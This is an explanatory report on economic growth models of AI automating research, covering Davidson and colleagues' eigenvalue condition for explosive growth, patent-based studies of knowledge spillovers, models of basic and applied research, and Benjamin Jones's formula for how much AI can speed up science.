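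## A network of software, hardware and general research

In GATE, software and hardware affect each other only by changing how much money there is for research. Davidson and colleagues also allow direct effects in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from May 2026. They treat research fields as a network in which progress in one can make research in another more productive. A single condition on the strength of these links, which can be checked by hand, determines whether growth is explosive in the strict sense.

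In the version fitted to data, the research fields are AI software, computer hardware and general research. General research raises productivity across the economy and is much broader than basic science, which is not a separate field in the network.

### Two fields that feed each other

The simplest example has only software, S, and hardware, H. With a fixed number of human researchers, the two technologies grow at the rates

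g_S = v_S H^φS S^(−βS)

g_H = v_H S^φH H^(−βH)

The β terms are the usual diminishing returns. The exponents φ are new. When hardware gets 1% better, software research becomes φS% more productive, and φH measures the effect in the other direction. Growth explodes if

φS × φH > βS × βH

An example with βS = 1, βH = 0.2 and, as an invented value, 0.5 for both φs shows why. Hardware that is 1% better makes software research 0.5% more productive. Software then rises above its old path until new ideas are 0.5% harder to find, which happens when software is 0.5% better. This makes hardware research 0.25% more productive. Hardware ideas get harder to find much more slowly, so hardware can improve by 0.25/0.2 = 1.25% before the added difficulty offsets the productivity gain. The original 1% improvement in hardware has led to a further 1.25%, and each later round adds more than the last. If both φs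 are 0.4 instead, the 1% leads to a further 0.8%, and later rounds shrink toward zero.

Neither field could explode alone. Software on fixed hardware would improve ever more slowly, and so would hardware with fixed software.

Under one-way coupling one of the φs is zero, so the link can't cause an explosion, however strong the other φ is.

A loop too weak to cause an explosion can still have a large effect. At a strength of 0.8, the rounds add up to five times the initial improvement, and at 0.9 to ten times. Small errors in the estimated links therefore matter most just below the threshold.

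### What the eigenvalue measures

With more fields, an improvement in one can affect another by many routes. Davidson and colleagues record these links in a matrix with a row for each field that receives knowledge and a column for each field that supplies it. Each entry, s, is φ divided by the receiving field's β. It is the percentage by which the receiving field eventually improves when the supplying field improves by 1%.

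Applying the matrix to a small improvement in every field gives the improvements that follow. Applying it to those gives the next round, and so on. In most networks, the proportions between the fields soon settle down, and every round then multiplies all the improvements by the same number, the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Growth is explosive if this eigenvalue is above 1, but if it is below 1, the rounds die away and the economy has a balanced growth path. In the two-field example, a full trip takes two rounds, so the eigenvalue is the square root of the trip's strength, which is 1.12 for a strength of 1.25 and 0.89 for a strength of 0.8.

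Adding a third field can cause explosive growth in two fields that would be stable on their own. In this example, again with invented numbers, the software-hardware loop stays at 0.8 and general research is added. Software that is 1% better raises general knowledge by 0.3%, 1% more general knowledge improves hardware by 1%, and 1% better hardware improves software by 0.4%, as before. This longer loop has a strength of 0.3 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.12. Both loops pass through software, so their strengths add up to 0.92, which is still stable. If software helped general research twice as much, the total would be 1.04 and all three fields would grow explosively. A model of software and hardware alone would still predict balanced growth, because nothing inside the AI sphere would have changed.

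### Evidence from patents

Economists used networks of this kind before applying them to AI. The largest eigenvalue has a slightly different role in Huang and Zenou's work, where it equals the growth rate of knowledge.

In Liu and Ma's *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (2021), researchers in each field build on the knowledge of all fields, and each field's knowledge has its own exponent. For each field's researchers, these exponents are assumed to add up to 1, so the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponents is also 1. If all stocks of knowledge rise by 1%, so does the flow of new ideas, which is just enough to keep growth steady. Liu and Ma made this assumption to get sustained growth that doesn't explode, because they wanted to know how a country should divide its researchers between fields.

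Liu and Ma estimate the links between fields from citations among more than 36 million patents from 1976 to 2020. Medical science, computing and semiconductors are among the most central of the 131 technology classes, meaning that many other fields build on them directly or indirectly. To check that citations track real flows of knowledge, they use changes in research taxes that make innovation cheaper in some fields for reasons unrelated to the science. A field's output responds to earlier innovation in the fields it cites, but not in the fields that cite it.

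This is good evidence that knowledge links exist and have a direction, but it is less useful for deciding whether AI is a separate sphere. The central position of semiconductors and computing shows that other fields draw on them, whereas AI's separateness depends on how much these two draw on other fields. Citation shares also can't be used to test for an explosion, because each field's shares add up to 100 percent regardless of the total strength of its links, and the eigenvalue depends on that total strength.

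In *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries*, Ngai and Samaniego (2008) use US patent citations to show that little knowledge passes between industries, but a lot passes between firms in the same industry. Growth in their model ultimately depends on population growth, as in Jones's. In the published version, *Accounting for research and productivity growth across industries*, Ngai and Samaniego (2011) conclude that diminishing returns to research explain more of the difference between industries than spillovers do.

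If spillovers between industries are weak, a model that leaves them out may lose little. But patents are a poor record of what industry takes from basic science, because most basic science never becomes a patent. Ngai and Samaniego suggest treating academic research as another sector of the network, perhaps split by discipline. They point out that academic research isn't independent of the economy, since it draws on commercial research and responds to incentives.

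### The calibrated condition

To fit the network to data, Davidson and colleagues add production and let AI do a share of the tasks in every sector. AI labour, the total work that AI systems can do, is the product of software efficiency, hardware efficiency and spending on chips. All sectors draw on it, which turns the eigenvalue condition into a sum.

If AI labour rises by 1% and AI does a share fS of the tasks in software research, research input there rises by fS%. The returns to software research are about 1, so software eventually improves by fS%, which adds fS% to AI labour. The returns to hardware research are about 5, so if AI does a share fH of the tasks there, the same 1% rise eventually adds 5 × fH% to AI labour.

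The other two sectors work through money. If AI does a share fY of the tasks in production, output eventually rises by fY%, and so do purchases of chips, provided they keep their share of spending. General research has returns of only 0.32. The higher productivity also leads to investment in ordinary machines, which raises output further. Dividing 0.32 by labour's share of income, about 0.6, allows for this and gives 0.53. The extra 1% of AI labour creates more than another 1%, and growth explodes, if

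1·fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA + fY > 1

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the same idea in terms of money in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers. They say growth is explosive when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

The result depends strongly on the large coefficient on hardware, which is uncertain. Luk (2025), in *Discussion of "Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?"*, commented on an earlier version for the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. He showed that if hardware had returns of 2 instead of 5, the share of tasks AI must do in every sector would rise from 13% to about 22%. The same formula gives the other thresholds in the last column of this table.

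| Where AI does the tasks | Share needed, hardware returns of 5 | Share needed, hardware returns of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every sector equally | 13% | 22% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 33% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 50% |
| Software research only | about 100% | about 100% |
| Production only | 100% | 100% |
| General research only | impossible | impossible |

The last row matches the single-stock models, in which automating research alone can't cause an explosion. If AI did all general research but no software or hardware research, the condition would require it to do 47% of the work that people now do in production. Ordinary machines already account for 40% of production, measured by income, so machines and AI together would account for 68%, the same total as in the single-stock models.

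By this formula, a task in hardware research counts for five times as much as one in production and about nine times as much as one in general research. (The column gives a ratio of about ten to production, which fits general research better.)

The 13% threshold can make an explosion look closer than it is. By August 2026, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development, twice the threshold, but that work was mostly software research. If AI did 26% of all software research, that would contribute 0.26 to the sum. AI would still need to do about 11% of tasks in hardware research, general research and production together.

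### AI that designs AI chips

The link from AI to hardware research already exists. AlphaChip, a system that Google DeepMind first described in 2020, arranges the components of a chip. It treats the job as a game, placing one component at a time and earning a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. It first practises on parts of earlier chips, and gets faster and better as it solves more layouts.

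According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip, an AI system that lays out chips, does in hours what takes people weeks or months. Google has used its layouts in every generation of the TPU since 2020, and the share of the chip that AlphaChip lays out has grown. Google trains and runs its AI models on TPUs, so advances in AI have helped it design the chips that later models use.

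Multiplying AlphaChip's share of the work by 5 would be a mistake, though, because the returns of 5 reflect growing transistor density, which comes more from advances in manufacturing than from better layouts. Layout is also only one step in design. To reach the 20% threshold through hardware alone, AI would have to do a fifth of the research that produced those returns, including work on materials and manufacturing processes that needs a laboratory or a factory.

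### How long an explosion takes

The sum determines whether growth explodes, and Davidson and colleagues use simulations to estimate when. Each simulation starts with AI taking over a given share of tasks.

| Tasks AI does from the start | Sum in the condition | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 years |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 years |

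The run with full software automation finishes first even though its sum is lower than in the 20% run. A likely reason is that software responds quickly. Each sector's returns measure the eventual effect of an improvement but not how long it takes, and hardware research with returns of 5 takes many years to reach its full effect.

Davidson and colleagues note that an economy that only just passes the threshold may take many decades to reach the singularity. Below the threshold, growth can speed up a great deal without exploding. They find that the economy's balanced growth rate doubles when AI does about 8% of tasks, at which point the sum is 0.6. Automating another five percentage points of tasks brings the economy to the threshold, so the same amount of additional automation has a far larger effect in a partly automated economy than in one with no automation.

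In the six-year run, software research contributes exactly 1, which is enough for steady exponential growth. Automating 5% of tasks in the other sectors contributes the remaining 0.33, so growth would still explode with software returns as low as about 0.67. Most of the central estimates are above that, including the 0.96 from OpenAI's data. But if software research also needs experiments, and the computing for them doesn't grow with the software, returns of 1 shrink to about a third. The sum is then 0.66, and growth doesn't explode unless AI does at least 10% of the tasks in the other sectors.

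Hardware research supplies three quarters of that 0.33. In the equations, better designs and higher output turn into working chips continuously. But a chip factory takes about two years to build, so only about three rounds of construction fit into six years, which is a reason to doubt the timing. Without the contribution from hardware research, the sum would be 1.08, close enough to the threshold for the explosion to take much longer.

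Ord suggests that the model may instead underestimate what self-improvement can do. Its software variable measures efficiency, so growth in software means more AI workers at a given level of ability, which he calls a "labour explosion". But companies could also use the research to make AI more intelligent, and presumably would when that paid better. He also shows that models built from power functions, as this one is, can't produce growth that outpaces every exponential but stays finite.

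### When people remain the bottleneck

The calibrated condition assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1, so plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. If AI does 20% of the tasks, 1% more AI labour adds 0.2% to what the sector's workforce can do, even if there is already a million times as much AI labour as human labour.

Davidson and colleagues call this an important simplification, and they think bottlenecks are a real feature of the economics of AI. When human tasks slow down the rest, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, an effect they call "endogenous dampening". Every coefficient in the sum then shrinks as AI labour grows, and an economy that began above the threshold can fall below it.

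Davidson and colleagues answer that AI can keep taking over new tasks. If it does so fast enough, the growing range of its work offsets the falling value of each additional worker, and they conclude that explosive growth remains possible.

The following rough calculation, which is not in the paper, estimates how fast is fast enough. It assumes that the elasticity between tasks is one half, the number of people is constant, and people move to whatever tasks remain. AI starts with 20% of tasks in every sector and supplies as much labour on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs.

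| AI labour compared with the start | Sum if AI still does only 20% of tasks | Share of tasks needed to keep the sum at 1.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 20% |
| 10 times | 0.18 | 44% |
| 100 times | 0.02 | 71% |
| 1,000 times | 0.002 | 89% |

A single tenfold increase in AI labour is enough to end the explosion if AI learns no new tasks. Chips alone provide such an increase in about two years at recent rates of growth. For the explosion to continue, AI has to move from a fifth of all tasks to more than two fifths in the same period, and each further step has to happen faster as growth accelerates.

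That pace may be realistic for AI research, since Tadepalli estimates that AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work every 131 days. The estimate doesn't cover chip factories or the rest of the economy, which the sum also depends on.

Consumer demand can also create a bottleneck. Luk points out that the model describes only what the economy can supply. If people keep buying about as much human company and care however cheap other goods become, these services will take up a growing share of spending. Luk also asks what motivates firms to innovate, which the model leaves out.

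Davidson and colleagues call their result "a statement about possibility". Besides human tasks, they mention the physical limits on building computers and how fast AI can take on new work. They treat the automation shares as inputs, so the model does not predict when AI will reach 13% of tasks.

### The missing link from science to AI

The general theory allows any field to help any other. In the calibrated version, Davidson and colleagues set all direct spillovers between fields to zero, so a new idea in physics or statistics doesn't make research on chips or software any more productive. General research also contributes nothing directly to what AI systems can do, because AI labour depends only on software, hardware and spending on chips. Science can therefore affect AI only by raising output, part of which buys chips.

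AI and general research are therefore coupled in both directions. AI speeds up general research by doing some of its tasks, while general research helps AI only by providing money. This loop is weak, contributing 0.03 of the total of 1.33 in the six-year run, and growth would still explode without it. For that run, treating AI as separate from general research would give almost the same answer, but only because the calibration has already removed the links that could have made a difference.

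The money loop gets stronger as AI takes over more of science. If AI automated all general research, the loop would contribute 0.53, and the share of tasks AI has to do in the other sectors would fall from 13% to about 7%. Even without any knowledge link from science to AI, fully automating science would bring the economy about halfway to an explosion.

If the foundation's better grants make general research 10% more productive, general productivity ends up about 3% higher, as before. Investment in ordinary machines turns this into 5% more output, which buys 5% more chips and so raises AI labour by 5% before any feedback. A 1% gain in the productivity of hardware research would have the same effect, because with returns of 5 it makes hardware 5% better. So if even a tenth of the foundation's improvement carried over to chip research, the link that the calibration leaves out would matter as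 much as the one it includes. Neither link can change when automation begins in the simulations, because automation is in place from the start.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which builds on this framework, also includes no link from outside science. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, five things accumulate: algorithms, data, and computing for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of three channels add up to more than 1. In the first, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the other two, more capable AI raises output, which pays for training computers and data or for the computers used in research. They estimated only the first channel, partly because they expect the other two to be slower. It provides about 60% of the strength needed for acceleration, so the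 other two would have to provide the remaining 40%.

Output in the model can also represent the revenue of a single AI company. This version of the money channel already operates, since AI companies buy chips with what their customers pay them. It requires no growth in the wider economy at first and no contribution from other sciences, so it is closer to a separate sphere than a loop through GDP is.

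Davidson and colleagues warn that their calibration ignores spillovers, which has two opposing effects. One is that the returns of 5 for hardware are too high if some of the progress in chips came from physics, chemistry or optics. If half of it did, the returns fall to 2.5. AI would then have to do 40% of hardware research, instead of 20%, to cause an explosion through hardware research, or 20% of the tasks in every sector, instead of 13%, to cause one through broader automation.

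The outside half still belongs in the matrix, as a link to hardware from the fields that supplied it. That link strengthens the loop only if AI can speed up those fields. If AI can do much of the work in physics and chemistry, automating general research matters far more than its coefficient of 0.53 implies. If that work depends on slow experiments that AI can't speed up, the outside contribution continues at its old pace and the explosion is harder to reach than the calibration suggests. General research is too broad a category to distinguish these cases, because it averages physics laboratories with all other research in the economy.

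## Models that give basic or applied research its own sector

Some growth models divide research by purpose. Applied research, unlike basic research, turns knowledge into something a firm can sell. One group of these models includes AI but not basic research, and another does the opposite.

### AI and applied research in one economy

Gersbach, Komarov and von Maydell (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence as Self-Learning Capital*, model an economy with three sectors. AI companies write algorithms, an applied research sector produces blueprints for products, and a third sector uses both to make goods. With a single AI company, the two technologies follow

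A_t = R_{t−1}^q (1 + θ_A l_A)

R_t = R_{t−1} (1 + θ_R l_R + ψ l_A)

A is the level of AI and R is the stock of blueprints. The shares of the workforce in AI and in applied research are l_A and l_R, and each θ measures how productive the workers in that sector are. AI improves with use, and more blueprints mean more uses, but with diminishing returns because the exponent q is between 0 and 1. If q is 0.5, doubling the blueprints makes AI 41% better.

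The coupling between applied research and AI is two-way in this model, but AI systems themselves don't contribute to research. Only the people who work in AI do, by exchanging ideas with applied researchers, and ψ measures how much this exchange helps. Once nobody works in AI, the coupling runs only from applied research to AI.

Skilled people choose the sector that pays them the most. AI wages rise with R^q and research wages rise with R, so research eventually pays more. Entrepreneurs, who own the AI companies, enter AI first and leave last. The growth rates in this table use the worker shares from the paper's numerical example, 10% entrepreneurs and 30% other skilled workers. They also use the paper's assumption that a person in AI adds a tenth as much to research as a researcher does. The growth rates are scaled so that the final rate is 2% a year.

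| Phase | Entrepreneurs | Other skilled workers | Growth of blueprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production | Production | 0% |
| 2 | AI | Production | 0.05% |
| 3 | AI | AI | 0.2% |
| 4 | AI | Applied research | 1.55% |
| 5 | Applied research | Applied research | 2% |

In the last phase, AI keeps improving although nobody works on it, because new blueprints keep giving it new uses. It improves more slowly than research does, and long-run growth depends only on the number of applied researchers and their productivity. Gersbach and colleagues describe the departure of all researchers from AI as a stark result of assumptions they made to keep the model solvable. It is also odd that people in the model build AI before anyone does applied research. The model also assumes that a fixed number of researchers produces constant growth forever, an assumption Jones replaced in 1995.

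The model is still useful for the foundation's question because it shows how faster research can slow AI down. If the foundation makes applied researchers 10% more productive, their wages rise, and with q at 0.5, skilled workers leave AI at a stock of blueprints 17% smaller than the one at which they would otherwise have left. If those workers had been making AI 20% better, AI immediately falls to 83% of its previous level. Blueprints then grow at 2% a year instead of 0.2%, but AI takes about 20 years to catch up with the level it would have reached if everyone had stayed. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The foundation therefore delays any level of AI that was due within those 20 years and brings later levels forward.

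### When to subsidise AI and when to tax it

In the market economy, skilled workers enter AI too late because AI companies have market power and hold wages down, and because workers ignore how their ideas would benefit applied research. Gersbach and colleagues correct this with a subsidy on the price of AI. If AI companies had no market power, the right subsidy would be ψ/θ_R, or 10% with the ratio used above. A tax that takes all AI profits removes entrepreneurs' extra reason to work in AI.

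Once all the skilled workers are in AI, the policy reverses. They tend to stay there too long because they ignore how a blueprint made today helps both later research and later AI. A tax on each sale of AI moves them into research sooner.

The argument for the later tax depends heavily on the model leaving out any contribution of AI systems to research. If AI did a share of research tasks, as in Davidson and colleagues' network, a tax on AI would make research more expensive, and an hour spent improving AI could produce more blueprints than an hour spent directly on blueprints. The result is best read as a warning about the period before AI can do much research, when work on AI takes skilled people away from other work.

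### AI that filters what researchers read

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats AI as a separate sphere that affects research but is not affected by it. AI improves at a fixed rate m, which nothing else in the model changes. The model's single research sector represents research in general, not basic science specifically.

In the model, AI condenses existing knowledge, and people combine the result into new ideas. The amount of knowledge that reaches researchers is x = N/A, where N is the stock of knowledge and A is AI capability, so better AI leaves them less to read. Each researcher's productivity is highest at some intermediate x, because researchers have too little to combine when x is low and are overwhelmed when it is high.

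Balanced growth requires a constant x, which means that knowledge must grow exactly as fast as AI. The stock of knowledge rises with the level of technology to the power ν, so technology grows at

g = m/ν

Population growth drives long-run growth in Jones's model but has no effect on it here. If the foundation makes every researcher 10% more productive, it raises the level of technology but does not change the growth rate, because AI determines that rate.

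The "AI trap" is a range just below the ideal amount of reading, where faster AI progress leads to useful material being filtered out and makes each researcher less productive. Mi and colleagues give the example of grooves designed for space shuttle runways, which engineers later used to make highways safer. A specialised AI tool at a road-building company might have discarded the runway research as irrelevant. Outside the trap, faster AI progress makes researchers more productive, either by letting them use more knowledge or by reducing an excess of it.

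Long-run growth still rises with m inside the trap, but the economy needs more researchers to achieve it. The model's formulas also limit how far productivity can fall. With invented values that satisfy the model's conditions (ν = 1, a risk-aversion parameter of 2, and a knowledge-burden parameter of 2), the trap covers amounts of reading from 61% to 100% of the ideal, and productivity can't fall below 61% of its peak. If AI progressed 50% faster, growth would be 50% higher and require at most two and a half times as many researchers.

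*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) takes a related approach and reaches a more pessimistic result. In its simulations, researchers choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. As AI takes over more tasks, they can end up combining closer ideas, and beyond a certain level of automation this slows the growth of knowledge.

Neither result rests on measured parameters. The long-run growth formula is also sensitive to a link that Mi and colleagues leave out, the effect of technology growth on AI growth. Suppose each extra percentage point of technology growth adds κ percentage points to AI growth. Then m is no longer fixed, and long-run growth becomes m₀/(ν − κ), where m₀ is the growth rate AI would have without help from research. With ν = 1 and κ = 0.5, long-run growth is twice what it would be without the link. Growth rises without limit as κ approaches ν, and balanced growth is impossible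 if κ exceeds ν.

### Basic research without AI

Growth models have given basic research its own sector for decades, but mostly in theoretical work. *Hierarchical Growth*, by Gersbach and co-authors, considers knowledge flowing from basic to applied research, from applied to basic, or both ways. In *Back to Basics*, Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019) believe they were the first to fit such a model to data on individual firms. The figures below are from that manuscript; the final version was published in 2021.

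In their model, basic research spills over both across industries and within them. The laser, for example, found uses in printers, fibre-optic cables, bar-code scanners and eye surgery, but a company that made only printers would have profited from just one of these. Within an industry, a basic discovery makes later applied work on the same product more fruitful until its effect wears off.

Firms underfund basic research because they can't use most of the spillovers. A firm can turn a discovery into a product only in industries where it already operates, which for the average firm is about two of the model's ten. University research is further limited because its discoveries reach consumers only after a company does applied work on them, which takes about five years on average.

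Akcigit and colleagues estimate the spillovers using a French survey of how much companies spent on each kind of research. If firms care about using their own discoveries, firms in more industries should do relatively more basic research, and they do. One additional industry is associated with a three-percentage-point increase in the ratio of basic to applied spending, about half the average ratio for a firm in a single industry. But basic research could also lead firms into new industries. To check, they use firms in which the French state held shares in 1985, since governments had merged many unrelated businesses into conglomerates. The estimated effect is then more than twice as large, so the main estimate may be too low.

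The main estimates are:

- A basic discovery has on average 0.12 additional immediate uses beyond the one intended, and firms fail to capture 68% of the cross-industry benefits.
- An applied innovation improves a product by 7.9% of the industry's average productivity if it builds on fresh basic research, and by 5.0% otherwise.
- A basic discovery stays fresh for about eight and a half years.

The second and third estimates rely on patent citations and use patents from public institutions as a proxy for basic research, which is rough because companies do basic research too.

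| Policy | Subsidy for applied research | Subsidy for basic research | Products with fresh basic research | Growth | Welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in France, 2000–2006 | 10% | 10% | 7% | 1.35% | – |
| Best equal subsidy | 30% | 30% | 13% | 1.68% | 0.6% |
| Best separate subsidies | 11% | 49% | 30% | 1.71% | 2.8% |
| Ideal allocation of researchers | – | – | 35% | 1.88% | 4.6% |

The ideal allocation raises basic research from 7% of research staff to 40% and cuts applied research. An equal subsidy for both kinds of research raises growth but does little for welfare, because it pays for applied research, which firms already do too much of. Separate subsidies would give firms a reason to relabel applied projects as basic, but the gains last until about half of applied spending is mislabelled. *Basically Trapped* (2025), which also models both kinds of research without AI, likewise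 finds that subsidies don't fix the shortage of basic research unless they target it.

In the model, 30 years of falling public research funding explain about half of the decline in US research productivity, which earlier sections took as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. If half of the decline since the 1930s had this cause, the economy-wide β of 3.1 would fall to about 1.6 and r would double to about 0.6. The estimate covers a shorter period, so the true correction is probably smaller. But someone forecasting AI-driven growth with a single-sector model of research could mistake a change in the mix of research for ideas getting harder to find.

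### Adding an AI sector

Gersbach and colleagues sketch one way to join the two kinds of model. They propose a publicly funded sector for basic research on AI, which would raise the productivity of AI in making goods by θ_B l_B a year, where l_B is the share of people working in the sector. This would matter most at the start, because nobody in their economy builds AI until the stock of blueprints passes a threshold, and an economy below the threshold never grows. With q at 0.5, making AI 10% more useful lowers the threshold by 17%. But the basic researchers have to come from AI, applied research or production, and Gersbach and colleagues do not work out the net effect.

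The structure of *Back to Basics* allows a rough estimate of the link from basic research to AI, if AI is treated as an average industry. Suppose the foundation raises the rate of basic discoveries everywhere by 10%. The share of products with fresh basic research goes from 7.2% to 7.9%, which makes the average applied innovation 0.4% larger. Discoveries that companies turn directly into products add about as much again, so AI would progress a little under 1% faster. (This is a calculation from the published estimates, holding the amount of applied research constant.)

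That is small, but there are good reasons not to apply it to AI. The model gives public labs the research technology of a one-product firm because data are lacking on what individual labs spend and produce. As a result, public labs employ nearly half of the basic research staff but make less than a fifth of all basic discoveries. AI may also draw on mathematics or physics much more or much less than average. Finally, the step sizes in the model never shrink, so an AI sector with its own diminishing returns would need a different equation.

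A proper version would need at least these numbers, none of which the models in this section estimate:

- how much a basic discovery improves later AI research, and for how long
- how much AI reduces the cost of a basic discovery, compared with an applied one
- how much of the basic research inside AI companies other fields can use
- how easily researchers move between AI, basic research and applied research.

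The first two are the knowledge links in each direction. The French method infers spillovers from what firms choose to fund, so it could help with the third if AI companies reported basic and applied spending separately. It would reveal little about discoveries that AI companies take from universities for free.

Recent work on AI and economic growth is moving towards models with more sectors, but not yet towards a separate sector for basic science. Cunningham and colleagues list separate research sectors for software, hardware and data among the next steps for their model. They also plan to add directed technical change, in which incentives determine which technology gets the research effort.

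### When AI takes researchers from science

In the equation for blueprints above, moving 1% of the workforce from applied research to AI lowers research growth by θ_R − ψ percentage points. The loss would disappear only if someone working in AI contributed as much to research as a researcher does, and Gersbach and colleagues assume the contribution is smaller.

How much this matters depends on how large AI is compared with the field it hires from. Suppose AI companies employ 10% of a fixed pool of researchers and then double their share to 20%, so that science loses 11% of its people. At the economy-wide r of 0.32, science's stock of knowledge eventually falls about 4% below its old path. AI, with an r of 1.2 and people as its only input, ends up 2.3 times as advanced. Even if 1% less science meant 0.5% less AI, the loss to science would leave AI only about 2% less advanced. That is small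 enough to leave out of a forecast of AI progress, but a forecast of science should include the 4% loss.

Hiring concentrated in a small field has a much larger effect, and AI companies have recruited heavily from university computer science. If they took half the researchers in a field whose results AI research uses directly, and that field also had an r of 1.2, its knowledge would eventually be 56% below its old path. With the same 0.5 link, AI would end up 1.5 times as advanced instead of 2.3 times. The gain from hiring also comes sooner than the loss, because published results take time to reach AI research.

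The researchers who leave for AI companies may also be the ones who would have helped science most. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) distinguishes ordinary scientists from those who are expert in AI. In its model, better AI raises scientific productivity more when a larger share of scientists are experts. When an AI company hires such an expert from a biology department, biology loses a researcher, and the next AI system raises productivity in biology by less.

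A positive knowledge link can hide this competition in the data. In *Back to Basics*, more university hiring pushes up wages and makes applied research more expensive for companies, but it also gives them more basic discoveries to build on. The two effects nearly cancel. When Akcigit and colleagues make public labs five times as productive, the best subsidy for companies falls only from 30% to 28%. So even if company research stays steady while universities expand, that isn't evidence that the two are independent.

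The supply of researchers is the main uncertainty. Gersbach and colleagues fix the number of skilled people, so once research pays better than factory work, everyone AI hires is taken from research. In *Back to Basics* anyone can do any job, and 86% of the workforce is in production, so an expanding AI sector could draw most of its workers from production. A fixed supply is more realistic over a few years, because training a scientist takes about a decade. Over several decades higher pay can bring more people into research, so the negative link between AI hiring and research should weaken.

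## Models of what AI can speed up inside science

AI companies hire researchers away from science, but their systems also do some of the work of the researchers who stay. How much this speeds up a field depends largely on the work AI can't do there. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) gives a formula for the speedup. The formula applies to one research goal at a time, from a drug for one cancer to productivity in the whole economy. It can be applied to basic science but has no separate term for basic science. (Benjamin Jones co-authored the task model of Aghion and colleagues with Charles Jones, whose 1995 paper gave the ideas production function its semi-endogenous form.)

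### A research budget split between people and machines

Suppose a laboratory divides a yearly budget D between tasks that machines do and tasks that people do, in whatever way gives the fastest progress. Then

dZ/dt = v Z^(1−β) D / [ f (μ/M)^b + (1 − f)(w/H)^b ]^(1/b)

Z is whatever the field is trying to improve, such as survival with a heart condition. Machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, do a share f of the tasks. They cost μ and have an average productivity of M, so a unit of machine work costs μ/M, while a unit of human work costs w/H. The exponent b is 1 minus the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When b is above zero, scarce tasks hold back the rest.

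With an elasticity of one half, b = 1/2. If people do every task at a price of 1, the square bracket equals 1. If AI then takes over half of the tasks with unlimited productivity, that half costs nothing and the bracket falls to 1/2. Its square is 1/4, so the field progresses four times as fast, the same gain as in the task model of Aghion and colleagues. The gain is finite because the other half of the tasks still costs money. Those tasks now get the whole budget, which doubles the work done on them. The other factor of two comes from removing any shortage of work on AI's half. If the researchers whose tasks AI took over can't do the remaining ones, perhaps because they are statisticians and the remaining work is surgery on mice, progress only doubles.

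The formula implies a simple ceiling. Let u be the share of a field's current spending that goes to tasks AI can't do or improve. Even unlimited AI then speeds up the field by at most u^(−1/b):

| Spending on tasks AI can't touch | Ceiling, elasticity 0.3 | Ceiling, elasticity 0.5 | Ceiling, elasticity 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 8 times |
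| 20% | 10 times | 25 times | 125 times |
| 5% | 72 times | 400 times | 8,000 times |

The best evidence on the elasticity is an earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about one half. But they compared teams of people, and people may substitute for each other more or less easily than machines do for people. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute the arithmetic of a large statistical regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly as fast.

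### Breadth matters more than brilliance

Wages make up about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD data. If every machine in research became infinitely productive while people kept their tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast at an elasticity of one half. If AI could take on only half of the non-wage tasks, with the rest being telescopes, buildings and materials, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

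Taking over people's tasks speeds up research far more. With unlimited productivity, AI that also did a quarter of these tasks would speed up research fourfold, and AI that did nine tenths would speed it up 225-fold. Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress towards a research goal tenfold. At this elasticity, AI must take over about half of people's research tasks to meet that definition, however intelligent it is. Beyond that point, the more tasks it takes over, the less productive it needs to be. If it does 60% of people's tasks, machines must become about 100 times as productive, but if it does 80%, about 10 times is enough.

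These multiples apply at the moment AI improves, and they shrink if ideas then get harder to find. With the economy-wide β of 3.1, a permanent 225-fold rise in research productivity eventually makes the stock of ideas 5.7 times as large as it would otherwise have been, and a 2.25-fold rise makes it 30% larger.

The formula also implies that better AI raises the value of better laboratories and quicker approval of trials. If half of a field's budget goes to laboratory tests and a foundation makes testing 10% more productive, the field moves about 5% faster. Once AI does the other half of the work at no cost, the same improvement makes the field move 10% faster.

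### What past automation suggests

To forecast growth, a modeller also needs to know how fast machines take over tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate this from US economic history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In research, for example, computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test (Charles Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

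Jones and Tonetti's data cover American private business since 1950, along with agriculture and four other industries. Official statistics record output, capital and wages but not which tasks machines perform. They therefore had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines had taken over by each decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over an average of 1.7% of the tasks people still did, and 4.2% in the computer industry.

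Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs, and 9.5 points faster in computers. The benefit of automation comes from this faster growth. A firm switches to a machine when the machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing, but productivity at the task then grows at the machine's rate. If automation had stopped in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then.

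The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement "the key 'weak link' in our results so far".

### Two futures

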